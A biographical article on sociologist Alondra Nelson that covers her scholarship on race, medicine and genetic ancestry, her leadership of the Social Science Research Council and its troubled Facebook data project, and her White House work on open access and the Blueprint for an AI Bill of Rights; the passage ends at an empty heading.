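# Alondra Nelson: scholar of science and race, White House science official and AI policy adviser

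## How did Alondra Nelson become a sociologist of science and a leader of research institutions?

Alondra Nelson is an American sociologist who studies science, technology and racial inequality. She taught at Yale University from 2002 to 2009 and at Columbia University from 2009 to 2019. From 2017 to 2021 she led the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), an independent non-profit that funds and organises social science research. Since July 2019 she has held the Harold F. Linder chair at the Institute for Advanced Study (IAS), an independent research centre in Princeton, New Jersey. Between 2021 and 2023 she served in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science, and she ran it for about eight months in 2022.

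Sociologists of science study how institutions, interests and social divisions shape scientific knowledge and technology, and how that knowledge and technology shape society in turn. For example, a geneticist wants to know whether a blood test for an inherited disease works, while a sociologist of science asks who paid to develop it, why this disease got a test before others did, which patients doctors offer it to, and what people do with the result. The sociologist can ask all this while accepting that the test is accurate. Nelson's interest is narrower. She told JSTOR Daily in *Alondra Nelson* (2020) that she wants to know how groups that scientists have mostly treated as objects of study come to produce scientific and medical knowledge themselves.

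### Training and the Yale post

Nelson earned a BA in anthropology at the University of California, San Diego, in 1994 and a PhD in American studies at New York University (NYU) in 2003, but has no degree in sociology. She described this path in a podcast interview with Flores (2024), *Bridging Science & Society*. She started college expecting to become a physician but found that she cared more about how inventions and ideas moved through the world after they were created. San Diego required anthropology students to study biological anthropology and archaeology as well as culture and language, so she kept taking science classes and went on digs. The astronaut Sally Ride taught her physics.

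She then applied almost entirely to anthropology programmes. The historian George Lipsitz, one of her teachers, suggested adding American studies at NYU, which had just hired a group of young scholars. She turned down Princeton and Columbia to go there, "for reasons I still don't quite understand". The programme left students to design much of their own coursework, and Nelson filled hers with graduate sociology. Near the end of her studies, the sociologist Troy Duster arrived from Berkeley and became a mentor. Duster had spent some thirty years making room in sociology for research that joined science, race and medicine, and Nelson credits people like him with helping her think that her own mix of subjects had a place there.

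Nelson's dissertation was about the health activism of the Black Panther Party, the Black political organisation of the 1960s and 1970s. She told JSTOR Daily that the idea came from a collection of essays on the Party, several of which mentioned in passing that members had run clinics or tested people for sickle cell anemia, an inherited blood disease. She wanted to know how activists who were mostly teenagers had come to do genetic screening. She had to learn a good deal of genetics to find out whether the Party's statements matched the science of the day, and whether people without medical training could have used the tests then available. Her advisers had warned her that work across disciplines meant becoming almost bilingual. Her book based on the thesis, *Body and Soul*, came out in 2011, eight years after she received her doctorate.

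Yale hired her into sociology and African American studies jointly, and this, more than the degree, is what made her a sociologist by profession. Nelson dates the post in her *Curriculum Vitae*: lecturer in 2002, assistant professor from 2003 to 2009. (The IAS has also credited her with an associate professorship at Yale. Neither she nor the American Academy of Political and Social Science, in *About Alondra Nelson*, lists one.)

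Nelson used methods that sociologists share with historians and anthropologists. For the Panther book she drew on archives and interviews. Her next subject was genetic ancestry testing, in which companies compare a person's DNA with reference samples to infer where some of their ancestors came from. To study it she relied on ethnography, spending time among the people she was studying and watching what they did. People she met during the research kept asking about her own ancestry, and she eventually took a test because, she said in *Alondra Nelson*, a 2014 Columbia University profile, "It became a credibility issue." She also did some quantitative work. In 2004 she and the sociologists Hannah Brückner and Ann Morning won a grant for a survey experiment on whether people hide their belief in biological races to give a socially acceptable answer.

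Other sociologists accepted Nelson's work as sociology. The Eastern Sociological Society gave *Body and Soul* its 2013 award for the best sociological monograph, and by 2019 she was chairing the American Sociological Association's section on science, knowledge and technology.

### Columbia and the new deanship

Columbia recruited Nelson in 2009 as an associate professor, split between the sociology department and the Institute for Research on Women and Gender. She became a full professor in 2013 and directed the institute for the following year. On July 1, 2014, she took over as dean of social science.

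Nelson was Columbia's first dean of social science. The EDU Ledger, a trade publication, reported at the time that the position was newly created, and Columbia also calls her the inaugural dean. The IAS goes further in its current profile, *Alondra Nelson*, and credits her with establishing Columbia's Division of Social Science, a claim that needs some qualification. Nicholas Dirks, an earlier dean of Arts and Sciences, set up the system of divisional deans in 2011, and the sciences had had a divisional dean since then, according to Columbia University's *Alondra Nelson and Sharon Marcus Take Leadership Roles in Social Sciences* (2014).

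As dean, Nelson was responsible for five departments (anthropology, economics, history, political science and sociology) and 28 cross-disciplinary research units. *Social Science Research Council Names Dean Alondra Nelson as Next President* (Columbia University, 2017) listed faculty appointments, financial planning and fundraising among her duties. She also oversaw the committee that reviews departments and research centres. It is less clear how much of this she could decide herself. Columbia Magazine, in *Deans of Social Science, Humanities Appointed*, wrote only that the new deans would "help to oversee" budgets and hiring, and they reported to an executive vice president.

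Nelson's clearest change was to have the social sciences plan together. She called division-wide faculty meetings to discuss priorities and possible collaborations, and made them the centre of a strategic planning process. Columbia's news office described this four months into her job, so its account is better evidence of her aims than of the results. Nelson, who told the university that "technology is a vector of power," also began research in these years on coding academies and non-profits that taught programming to women and minorities.

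### The Social Science Research Council

In February 2017 the SSRC named Nelson its next president, for a five-year term starting September 1. She succeeded Ira Katznelson, another Columbia professor. The council, founded in 1923, was then running 22 programmes, from graduate fellowships to work on peacebuilding in Africa.

Nelson grouped the programmes into clusters and added several of her own because, as she explained in the SSRC's *2019 President's Report* (2019), large companies now employed many social scientists and held much of the data, while the federal government and big foundations had changed what they funded. One new programme, MediaWell, gathered research on disinformation from fields whose members seldom read one another's work. Another brought together scholars of climate change around the Indian Ocean and aimed to give researchers based in the region an equal role in designing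 the studies. The council also launched the Just Tech Fellowship. According to the MacArthur Foundation, one of its funders, the fellowship pays for two years of full-time research on technology and justice and helps with the cost of health care and dependants.

The council's board chair credited Nelson with raising nearly $50 million for social research in a letter praising her as she left the presidency. The letter has no breakdown by year or donor. For comparison, the council expected to award $12.6 million in grants in 2020.

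### The Facebook data project

The most ambitious of the new programmes, the Social Data Initiative, began in April 2018 but went wrong. Nelson announced it in her *Statement from SSRC President Alondra Nelson on the Social Data Initiative*, soon after the press revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Facebook would open data to social scientists for the first time through independent peer review, beginning with research on elections. Nelson argued that private companies held most of the records social science now needed, and that somebody had to build a respectable way to access them.

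Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford had designed the scheme. Their organisation, Social Science One, dealt with Facebook and worked on the datasets. The SSRC recruited the peer reviewers, ran a separate ethics review and paid out the grants, with money from foundations ranging from the Omidyar Network to the Charles Koch Foundation. Facebook contributed no money to the research and had no veto over publication. The SSRC never held any data, as it told applicants.

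This division of labour kept the company from influencing the choice of researchers, but it also meant that the SSRC was making grants for research on material it did not control. Nelson's remaining leverage was that the council could leave, and she wrote at the outset that it would have "no qualms about withdrawing".

Researchers chiefly wanted a dataset called "URL shares", a record of the web links that people posted on Facebook. The Chronicle of Philanthropy, in *Facebook Gives Researchers Too Little Data to Complete Project, Donor Says* (2019), reported that the original terms covered every link that at least 20 accounts had shared, at least once publicly. The researchers expected this to mean 2 million different links a week. In April 2019 the council named the first twelve projects in *The Social Science Research Council Announces the First Recipients*. Their topics included the 2018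 Italian election, false news in Chile and hyperpartisan news in Brazil. In *First Grants Announced for Independent Research on Social Media's Impact on Democracy*, written for Facebook, Schrage and Nayak (2019) counted more than 60 researchers in 11 countries. By August there were 83 researchers.

The data had still not arrived, and BuzzFeed News reported in *Facebook Said It Would Give Detailed Data To Academics. They're Still Waiting* that the grantees were frustrated and disagreed about why. Joshua Tucker of NYU did not think Facebook was stalling for its own sake. An unnamed person close to the talks suspected the company feared what researchers might find. On August 27 the funders wrote to the SSRC that the scholars had received only part of the data they had been led to expect, that some could not do their approved research at all, and that Facebook could offer no firm timetable. The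 funders recommended winding the project down if the full dataset did not arrive by September 30.

Nelson accepted the recommendation the same day, and the SSRC immediately paused all reviews. It promised to pay current grantees in full and never ask for the money back, whatever Facebook delivered. If the deadline passed, it would also fund the most recently approved scholars if they could manage with the data already available. Nelson added that she was "immensely proud" of the partnership's work. The council shielded most of its researchers from a failure they hadn't caused. But the funders set the deadline and the consequence of missing it, and Nelson's early warning about withdrawal seems to have played little part.

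In September, Facebook released a reduced dataset. It held about 32 million links, according to Social Science One, but included only those that users had shared publicly more than 100 times, and it did not show who had seen or clicked on them. The funders did not think this was enough, and the Hewlett Foundation announced that they would give no further support and that the original project would finish at the end of the year. John Arnold, whose foundation was one of the funders, complained that the data could not answer most of the questions researchers had proposed, and admitted to some cynicism in hindsight. Jesse Blumenthal of the Charles Koch Institute was less critical, saying that everyone had acted in good faith and that many countries' privacy laws had made the job very hard.

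Facebook's academic partners gave two different accounts. In a joint statement with the company, Social Science One thanked the SSRC and the funders for what it called a planned one-year term, and said that more than 60 researchers already had some data. But on December 11, 2019, King and Persily joined Social Science One's European advisers in calling the situation "untenable". They credited Facebook with being the first company to try such a partnership, and asked public authorities to specify what platforms could lawfully share.

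The fuller dataset appeared in February 2020, after the SSRC's involvement had ended. It covered 38 million links, with total views, clicks and reactions by age, gender and country. King and Persily wrote in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that they had expected the work to take two months, but it took twenty, most of them spent negotiating. Facebook sometimes held that European privacy law and its settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission barred researchers from analysing records of individuals, even with the names removed. King and Persily disagreed, but acknowledged that Facebook, unlike them, had just paid a five-billion-dollar fine.

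The compromise was differential privacy, a technique that adds calibrated random noise to the figures so that nobody can work out whether a given person is in them. The noise also hides small groups and makes most estimates less certain. King and Persily compared it to working with a large sample instead of the whole population. In a post by Nayak (2020), *New privacy-protected Facebook data for independent research on social media's impact*, Facebook said it had spent more than $11 million and used more than 20 full-time staff.

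The data were still faulty. In September 2021 Facebook disclosed that it had left out US users with no detectable political leaning, about half of its users in the country. In an addendum to their research note on bias in the dataset, Allen and colleagues had to check how much the error affected their findings.

The funders were right that Facebook had not delivered what it promised on time. Its motive is less clear, though the months of legal argument that King and Persily describe make caution a likelier explanation than a plan to deceive. The SSRC kept at least some of its backers' trust. In December 2019 the Omidyar Network gave it money for a new two-year project on social media data. Kubzansky and Drinkwater (2019), in *A New Initiative to Explore the Impact of Social Media on Democracy*, wrote that this time they wanted a clearer commitment from any company before paying for research,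 and ways of working that did not depend on a company's goodwill.

### Leaving the council, and the Linder chair

Nelson had arranged to leave the SSRC before she joined the Biden White House in 2021, although *Anna Harvey Stepping Down as SSRC President* (Social Science Space, 2025) gives the White House job as her reason for leaving. The SSRC's *Board Kicks Off Search for Next Leader*, dated June 6, 2020, announced that she would step down in the early fall of 2021, about a year before her term ended, to spend more time on research at the IAS. The political scientist Anna Harvey took over on July 1, 2021, slightly ahead of that plan.

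By then Nelson had held the Linder chair for two years. The appointment took effect on July 1, 2019, and she remained president of the SSRC. In the Institute's announcement, *Sociologist Alondra Nelson Joins Faculty of the School of Social Sciences*, Didier Fassin, a professor in the school, cited her recognition in several fields and outside universities, and expected her to work with the Institute's historians, mathematicians and natural scientists. The announcement also described what the Institute considered distinctive in her scholarship. Sociologists had long studied how societies construct race, while Nelson had examined how social groups adopt or resist ideas of race from anthropology and medicine.

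The Institute also named artificial intelligence, alongside genetics, as a field in which she was influential. In 2019 her influence in AI rested more on advisory work than on books. Her *Curriculum Vitae* of July 2019 lists seats at the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two New York research centres that study the social effects of computing. It also lists a co-written article on responsible research with big data and a book in progress on how OSTP had handled the politics and ethics of new technology under President Obama, but many more of the publications listed are on genetics, medicine and race.

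## What do Nelson's books argue about science, medicine and race?

Before she entered government, Nelson wrote two books, *Body and Soul* (2011) and *The Social Life of DNA* (2016). She also co-edited two collections, *Technicolor* (2001) and *Genetics and the Unsettled Past* (2012).

### Technicolor and Afrofuturism

Nelson was a graduate student when *Technicolor: Race, Technology, and Everyday Life* came out. She and her co-editor, Thuy Linh Tu, asked how ideas about race had shaped the new information technologies of the time. The Institute for Advanced Study says scholars widely cite the collection as one of the first works on race and technology.

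A year later, in *Future Texts*, her introduction to a special issue of the journal *Social Text*, Nelson (2002) objected to two popular stories about the internet. In one, computers would free everybody from race. The telephone company MCI claimed in a 1997 television commercial that there was no race, gender or age online, and the psychologist Timothy Leary predicted that technology would make the human body a matter of personal whim. In the other, Black Americans were on the wrong side of a "digital divide", falling behind because they lacked computers and skills. Nelson thought both stories treated race as a liability, "either negligible or evidence of negligence".

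Nelson accepted that access to technology differed by race, gender, income, region and age, but she objected that public discussion reduced these gaps to race. She argued that this hid the economic inequality behind them, which was much older than the internet, and revived an old belief that Black people are bad with machines. One of her examples is a Land Rover advertisement in a South African magazine that uses a Himba woman from Namibia to represent the past and the new model to represent the future. The woman stands bare-breasted and alone in the desert while the car speeds away, and its draught pulls her breasts after it.

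Nelson answered the claim that Black people stood outside technological progress with a list of Black inventors and entrepreneurs, among them Madam C. J. Walker, who built a fortune on beauty products, and John Henry Thompson, who created the programming language Lingo. She also credited Garrett Morgan with inventing the traffic light in 1923, but some American cities already had electric traffic lights when he patented one signal design that year. Her examples rebut the claim, but they don't show how many Black households could get online in 2002.

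Nelson's alternative was Afrofuturism, a term the critic Mark Dery had coined in 1993. In the autumn of 1998 she founded an online discussion list with that name. She described its subject as "sci-fi imagery, futurist themes, and technological innovation in the African diaspora". Early members discussed digital activism, the arrival of MP3s, and whether engineers could design technology based on African mathematical principles.

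Nelson took Ishmael Reed's 1972 novel *Mumbo Jumbo* as her model. It is set in the 1920s but has a character who watches his enemies on video. Reed used the past to make predictions about the future, whereas the Italian Futurists of 1909 had wanted to discard the past, and Nelson thought the internet enthusiasts of the 1990s were repeating them. So Afrofuturism, as she used the word, is a way of thinking about technology that starts from Black history, and it includes more than science fiction by Black writers. In a later research proposal for the Bayreuth Academy, Nelson recalled that she was drawn to it because the usual images of science portrayed women and people of color as "throwbacks and speed bumps".

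### The Black Panthers as a health movement

In *Body and Soul*, Nelson argues that the Black Panther Party was a public health movement as well as a radical political one.

The Party required each chapter to run a free clinic, according to Publishers Weekly's *Body and Soul*. Leading Change Network's *Body and Soul* describes how clinic workers gave basic preventive care, tested people for lead poisoning and high blood pressure, and helped them with housing. Angela Last, who reviewed the book for *Society & Space*, valued the book's attention to the dull parts of this work. Volunteers, who seem to have been mostly women, went round with clipboards to ask neighbours about their health, raised money for supplies, drove improvised ambulances and took cervical smears. Medical professionals taught the volunteers medicine and learned the Party's political theory from them in reading groups.

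In Nelson's account, the revolutionary party took on this work because poor Black Americans could not get ordinary care and because doctors had experimented on them and sterilised them. Nelson calls the Party's response "social health", meaning that its members saw a sick person's body and the state of society as parts of one problem, so that treating patients and demanding justice belonged together. They had many precedents, including an earlier movement to build Black hospitals, Mao's "barefoot doctors", and the 1948 constitution of the World Health Organization, which declared health a right.

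The sickle-cell campaign is Nelson's main example of activists using medical science. Sickle cell anemia develops in people who inherit the sickle gene from both parents. People who inherit it from only one parent are carriers, who are usually healthy but can pass the gene on. Doctors had largely ignored the disease, which in the United States mostly affects Black people, so the Party offered blood tests to identify carriers and counselling to explain what the results meant for their children. Party members did not dispute the genetics, but they blamed the neglect of the disease on politics.

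Nelson also reports the campaign's failures. Both the Party and official institutions sometimes misread test results, and there was panic and distrust about the disease's origins and treatment. Still, the screening programme came to look like both a model for government agencies and an embarrassment to them.

The Party took the opposite position on violence, which some researchers of the period treated as a medical problem with causes in the bodies and brains of violent people. Party members fought this research, partly through the courts. Their best-known target was a centre for the study of violence planned at the University of California, Los Angeles, which never opened. They argued against theories that Black people were biologically inferior, and saw the violence research as a way of blaming individuals for the effects of poverty and discrimination.

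These two campaigns are the strongest part of the book because they rule out the explanation that the Panthers simply distrusted science. The Panthers accepted biology as the cause of a blood disease but rejected it as the cause of violence. Nelson's archives and interviews are good evidence that health was central to the Party's work, but weaker evidence that its clinics made neighbourhoods healthier. She describes sabotaged equipment and volunteers who didn't turn up.

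Last's main reservation is about what followed, when the federal government increased its own health provision while intimidating activists through COINTELPRO, the FBI's covert programme against political groups. A government can pay for genetic screening and leave bad housing and bad hospitals as they are, and the original demand then disappears. Last asks whether activists can frame an issue so that no "band-aid" solution can do this, and finds no rousing answer in the book. Nelson does give a partial answer. She uses her idea of social health to explain what a screening programme loses when officials adopt it without the politics, and she acknowledges that gains in health care often meant giving up the longer view. But she explains how this happened better than she explains how to prevent it.

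*Body and Soul* won the Eastern Sociological Society's Mirra Komarovsky prize, a Distinguished Contribution to Scholarship award from the American Sociological Association, the Letitia Woods Brown Award, and the Association for Humanist Sociology's best-book award. It was also a finalist for the C. Wright Mills Award. Readers returned to it during the COVID-19 pandemic, when Black Americans were dying at much higher rates than white Americans. In *Reading Body and Soul During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a reviewer for Science for the People wrote that the Panthers' model of health care still had much to offer.

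### What an ancestry test can show

Nelson's next two books turned from health care to genetics. In *Genetics and the Unsettled Past*, she, Keith Wailoo and Catherine Lee collected studies of how DNA is used in commercial genealogy, criminal forensics, law and drug development. The shared worry was that these uses might give new authority to the idea that race is biological, and might lead people to use genetics to settle questions about history.

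*The Social Life of DNA* starts from a question Nelson described to Angrist (2017) in *Q&A with Alondra Nelson*: why would African Americans send their saliva to a genetics company after eugenics and the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated? She assumed they would stop if they knew better, but the Black genealogists she met were already suspicious. They were also curious and keen on science.

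She found another reason in the courts. In *How Genetics Is Playing a Surprising Role*, an extract from the book, Nelson (2016) describes the effect of the Innocence Project, a legal organisation that uses DNA evidence to free wrongly convicted prisoners, many of them Black. A genealogist she calls Pat, who had worked in a crime lab, saw no reason to doubt the technology. Nelson was less comfortable with it because police were collecting DNA from people they had arrested but not yet charged. Police could also search their databases for relatives of suspects, which put innocent families under suspicion.

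Much of the book concerns one company, African Ancestry, and its co-founder, the geneticist Rick Kittles. Columbia Magazine's *The Double-Edged Helix* describes how Nelson took an ancestry test: she swabbed the inside of her cheek, posted the swab, and six weeks later received a certificate naming the part of Africa where her ancestors had lived. Her result linked her to the Bamileke people of Cameroon.

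The company sells two tests. The maternal test reads mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit only from their mother, and the paternal test reads the Y chromosome, which fathers pass to sons. Women have no Y chromosome, so they need a male relative to take the paternal test for them. Both kinds of DNA change very little from one generation to the next, so the company can look for close matches among samples from present-day African populations. The tests appeal to descendants of enslaved people because written records of their ancestors are so poor. The 1870 census was the first to list most Black Southerners by name.

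But each test follows a single line of descent. Ten generations back, a family tree has 1,024 places, and the maternal and paternal tests each trace one of them. The people in the other 1,022 could have come from anywhere. The tests also match customers with people living now, whose own ancestors may have moved or married into other groups, and the accuracy of a match depends on the company's collection of samples. A researcher named Jackson told Smithsonian Magazine in *Family Ties* that scientists could at best assign someone to a part of West Africa, and that the database was not nearly big enough for an accurate match. Jackson expected things to be clear "in about 50 years".

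Neither test can identify an ancestor by name. Genealogists who want names combine DNA with family records. In an interview with Yates (2024), *Can genetic genealogy restore family narratives disrupted by the slave trade?*, the anthropologist LaKisha David describes this combination as a way to find living relatives as well as origins.

### The burial ground and reconciliation projects

Nelson is most interested in what people do with their genetic ancestry results. She calls some of these uses "reconciliation projects", in which people turn to genetic ancestry to repair or reckon with the injuries of slavery. The idea has roots in human rights work abroad, where investigators used DNA to identify people killed by Argentina's military dictatorship and victims of apartheid in South Africa.

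The African Burial Ground in lower Manhattan is an early American case. In 1991, work on a federal office building uncovered a colonial cemetery for Africans, most of them enslaved. Black New Yorkers objected to how the first team of scientists was handling the remains. They wanted different scientists to study the remains and ask questions that mattered to descendants. The skeletons went to Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, where researchers studied about 400 of them. Kittles compared DNA from the remains with African samples to find out where the dead had come from.

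Lawyers soon cited the Howard research in the complaint for *In re African American Descendants' Slave Litigation* (2004), where they wrote that many of the dead were children under 15 and that malnutrition was the most common cause of death. This lawsuit had first drawn Nelson to the political uses of genetics.

### The reparations suit

In 2002 Deadria Farmer-Paellmann, who had studied law, and other plaintiffs began suing American companies that they accused of profiting from slavery. A panel of judges combined the nine suits before Judge Charles Norgle in Chicago. The 18 defendants in the combined complaint included the bank FleetBoston, the insurer Aetna, and railway and tobacco companies. The plaintiffs wanted the companies to open their records and give up the profits.

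Norgle dismissed the case on January 26, 2004. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Descendants of African Slavery* lists several grounds, including the age of the claims and Norgle's view that reparations were a matter for Congress and the president. Another ground, lack of standing, led to the use of DNA. To sue in federal court, plaintiffs must show that the defendant's conduct injured them personally. Norgle found that these plaintiffs had alleged no specific connection between themselves and the companies, but he left them free to try again.

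Farmer-Paellmann knew Kittles from graduate school, and the plaintiffs now offered results from African Ancestry as evidence. She said the tests had proved "beyond a doubt" that the two sides' forebears had a fiduciary relationship, meaning a legal duty of trust, as PBS NewsHour reported from the book. Norgle dismissed the case again in July 2005, this time for good. The plaintiffs' appeal brief, *In re African-American Slave Descendants Litigation* (2005), quotes his finding that "merely alleging some genealogical relationship" to enslaved people was not enough.

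The tests didn't help the plaintiffs, who had to connect a living person to a particular enslaved ancestor, that ancestor to a particular company, and the company's conduct to a loss the living person had suffered. A match with a present-day African population establishes none of these links, because it concerns where a family line was before the Atlantic crossing, while the companies' alleged wrongs took place in America. Farmer-Paellmann's best link to a defendant came from written records. Aetna acknowledged that it had once insured a slave called Abel, and her great-great-grandfather, also called Abel, was enslaved in the same region.

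Speaking to Jeffries in *Why Science Can't Be Silent*, Nelson drew a comparison with the Grandmothers of the Plaza de Mayo, who look for children stolen during the Argentine dictatorship. They need to know whether a particular child is a particular woman's grandchild, and a DNA test can establish this because the genetic distance is short.

Better DNA tests would not have saved the American case either. The appeal ruling of December 13, *In re African-American Slave Descendants Litigation* (Posner, 2006), never mentions DNA. Posner reasoned that even if a plaintiff could prove descent from a slave whom Aetna had insured, the plaintiff would still have to show that without the insurance the ancestor would have been free, would have earned and saved wages, and would have left money that reached a descendant several generations later. Posner thought no court could establish this. He also held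 that "the wrong to the ancestor is not a wrong to the descendants", since otherwise people could sue over injuries a thousand years old. A few plaintiffs avoided that objection by saying they represented their ancestors' estates, but he ruled that their time limit for suing had passed long ago.

The plaintiffs won part of their appeal. They had also complained that some companies misled customers about their past dealings in slavery, and that the plaintiffs had therefore bought products they would otherwise have refused. Posner sent these consumer-protection claims, which needed no proof of ancestry, back to the lower court without judging their merits. The Columbia University profile of Nelson says that the plaintiffs lost their appeal, but that is true only of the slavery claims. The law professor Sebok (2006), in *A Federal Court of Appeals Revives a Class Action Seeking Compensation*,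 called the ruling a bit of a paradox, conservative on slavery and extremely liberal on consumer fraud.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and nobody received anything from the suit. When PBS asked Nelson in 2016 what had come of it, she replied, "I haven't received my check yet, Hari." The last recorded activity was in 2011, and the Clearinghouse lists the relief granted as "None".

Nelson also took the suit seriously because she saw it as an attempt to make racial inequality visible when many Americans wanted to believe it was over. That is a fair account of why people brought it, and it had some public effect. Two banks admitted ties to slavery, though neither admission depended on anyone's DNA. According to the appeal brief, Bank of America (which had absorbed FleetBoston) did so in 2004, and JPMorgan Chase acknowledged in 2005 that two of its predecessors had profited from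 the slave trade.

### Does ancestry testing make race genetic?

A serious objection to reconciliation projects is that they may strengthen the idea they are meant to fight. People who look to a laboratory to learn who they are may come to think of race as genetic. In a 2008 paper, Nelson examined whether this is the main effect of ancestry testing. She found that test-takers interpreted their results actively, building new identities and relationships around them, including ties of kinship that no test had established. In *The Social Life of DNA* she writes that race is "fundamentally a political category", a way of sorting people that justifies inequality, even when people discuss it in biological terms. Nelson herself therefore rejects the genetic view of race, but customers may still read their results that way.

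Science for the People's *Racism and Repair*, a review essay written after the murder of George Floyd in 2020, makes a different criticism of the book. The reviewer reads it as a product of the supposedly color-blind Obama years, when radical racial politics seemed to be fading and genetic genealogy could look like a route to reconciliation, but grants that Nelson does not share the period's illusions. She had herself argued that activists took up DNA because the older language of civil rights was losing its moral authority. If she was right, DNA should have mattered less once mass protest returned, so the reviewer's sense that the book had dated fits her explanation fairly well.

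*The Social Life of DNA* was a finalist for the 2017 Hurston/Wright Legacy Award for nonfiction and later received an honourable mention for the Diana Forsythe Prize in the anthropology of science and technology. Nelson continued this work in the *British Journal of Sociology* annual lecture, listed in LSE's *The Social Life of DNA* (2017), and in a special issue of that journal about Georgetown University, where genetics and genealogy were part of an effort to reckon with the university's history of slavery.

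In all these books, Nelson argues convincingly that people whom scientists had studied, harmed or overlooked also question science and use it for their own purposes. How much they could achieve depended on what they controlled. The Panthers chose which disease to focus on, trained the volunteers and ran the clinics, while the reparations plaintiffs had to rely on a company's reference samples and then a judge's definition of injury.

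## What did Nelson do at the White House science office?

Nelson joined OSTP, the White House science office, in January 2021 as its first deputy director for science and society. Congress created the office in 1976. Its staff, who numbered about 150 in Nelson's time, advise the president, coordinate science policy across federal agencies and help the budget office review research spending. The office doesn't regulate companies or run the government's large research programmes, so most of its policies take effect only when other agencies act on them.

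The office had employed social scientists before, but in more junior posts. One was the assistant director for social, behavioral and economic sciences, a job last filled under President Obama. In *Biden Administration Announces Science Team*, COSSA expected Nelson's job to be broader and more senior than that one. COSSA represents social science associations in Washington, and the SSRC was a member. Nelson already knew OSTP from working on her book about the office under Obama. She had not published the book by February 2022, when her official biography still listed *The Social Life of DNA* as her most recent work.

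### Scientific integrity and equitable data

Nelson spent much of her first year on two of Biden's first directives. One, on scientific integrity, was meant to stop officials from suppressing or altering scientific findings for political reasons. Nelson co-led the task force that reviewed agencies' rules. In January 2022 it recommended that the rules cover officials who manage or communicate science as well as scientists.

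The other directive, on racial equity, set up a working group on equitable data. In April 2022 the group urged agencies to break their statistics down by characteristics such as race, disability and income. For example, an agency that knows only its overall approval rate cannot tell whether it turns disabled people away more often than others. The White House credited Nelson with "a key role in overseeing" both directives, but that description doesn't show which recommendations were hers.

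### Running the office

Eric Lander, the geneticist who directed OSTP, resigned on February 7, 2022, after Politico revealed that a White House investigation had found he mistreated staff. Biden split Lander's job between Nelson and Francis Collins, who had recently retired as head of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), until the Senate could confirm a successor. Nelson performed the duties of director, and Collins became acting science adviser to the president.

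Splitting the roles was unusual because every OSTP director since 1976 had also been the president's science adviser, according to Scientific American's *Two Scientists Will Replace U.S. Science Adviser Eric Lander*. The White House said it wanted a strong OSTP but also special attention to a new biomedical research agency and a cancer programme. Neal Lane, who had been President Clinton's science adviser, told the magazine that the split could not be a permanent solution. He said only OSTP had the expertise to advise on all of American science and technology, so its director should advise the president. Under the new arrangement, which did not last, Nelson had OSTP's staff while Collins held the adviser's title.

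In her first remarks to the office's staff, which the White House published, Nelson made three commitments, the first of which was to the staff themselves. Thomas (2023) reported in *Alondra Nelson Leaving OSTP* that she worked to rebuild the office's culture. She led the office until October 3, 2022, when Arati Prabhakar took over as both director and science adviser. Nelson then went back to her deputy post, left the government on February 10, 2023, and returned to the Institute for Advanced Study.

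### The Nelson memo

On August 25, 2022, Nelson signed a memorandum telling federal agencies to make the research they fund free to read as soon as it is published. Researchers call it the Nelson memo.

Nelson's policy on public access to research replaced a weaker one from 2013. John Holdren, Obama's science adviser, had asked agencies that spent more than $100 million a year on research to make the resulting papers public, but publishers could keep them behind a paywall for up to 12 months. Nelson ended the optional delay and extended the policy to every agency that funds research. Her policy also covered certain data behind the papers, as Thomas noted. Agencies had until the end of 2024 to publish their new rules and until December 31, 2025, to put them into effect.

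The Association of American Publishers complained that the administration had made a decision with serious economic effects without formal consultation. Libraries have less reason to buy subscriptions if they can get many of the papers free on the day they appear. Publishers can charge authors instead, but that moves the cost to researchers and their grants. The complaint about consultation is only partly fair, because OSTP had asked for public comment on open access in 2020, under President Trump, though it did not hold a new round before Nelson signed.

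The policy stayed in place after the change of president, at least at NIH, the largest public funder of biomedical research. NIH had planned to start at the end of 2025, but Trump's appointees moved the date up, and the rule has applied to papers accepted since July 1, 2025. That month NIH also announced a plan to limit the publication fees its grants could cover, which suggests the worry about cost was real.

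### From a magazine article to the Blueprint

Nelson's best-known project at OSTP began publicly on October 8, 2021, with a Wired article, *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World*. In it, Lander and Nelson (2021) argued that Americans now needed protection from powerful new technologies, as the original Bill of Rights had protected them from a powerful new government. They suggested four rights: to know when AI influences a decision about one's civil rights, to be free of AI that nobody has carefully audited, to be free of pervasive or discriminatory surveillance, and to have recourse when harmed by an algorithm.

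They also suggested that the federal government could enforce these rights by refusing to buy software that violated them, requiring its contractors to comply, or adopting new laws.

OSTP then spent a year consulting the public through panels, listening sessions, meetings and an email address. It also issued a formal request for information, but only about biometric technologies, such as facial recognition, which identify people or infer things about them from their bodies and behaviour.

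The result, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), came out on October 4, the day after Nelson handed the office to Prabhakar. It has five principles:

- Automated systems should be safe and effective.
- They should not discriminate.
- People should have control over data about them.
- People should know when a system is being used and why it reached its result.
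- People should be able to opt out, where appropriate, and reach a human who can fix problems.

A much longer technical companion gives examples and practical steps for each.

The Blueprint covers automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources or services. Almost any software that helps to make a decision counts as an automated system, so coverage depends mostly on a system's potential effects. The test includes a simple formula that ranks applicants for housing benefit but normally excludes a sophisticated AI opponent in a video game. OSTP used this two-part test rather than defining AI because definitions of AI go out of date and simple tools can do the same harm as sophisticated ones.

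### What the principles mean for a hiring tool

One of OSTP's examples is a hiring tool that learned from the records of a company's employees, who were mostly men. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

A company following the Blueprint would consult job applicants and outside experts before building such a tool. It would test whether high scorers could do the job, and be prepared to abandon the tool if they couldn't. It would also compare the results for men and women. Deleting the word "women's" might not be enough, because the software could penalise the name of a women's college instead. OSTP calls such a stand-in for a protected characteristic a proxy, and recommends that developers look for and remove proxies. The company needs to know applicants' sex to run these tests, but it should store that information separately from the data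 the tool uses.

The company would collect only the data it needed for hiring. It would tell applicants that it used the tool and who was responsible for the tool. Rejected applicants would be told why, and could ask a trained person to reconsider the decision.

OSTP wrote on the second page that the Blueprint is "non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy". A company that rejected women because of their sex could still break existing civil rights law, but the Blueprint added no legal duties of its own.

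### Who wrote it?

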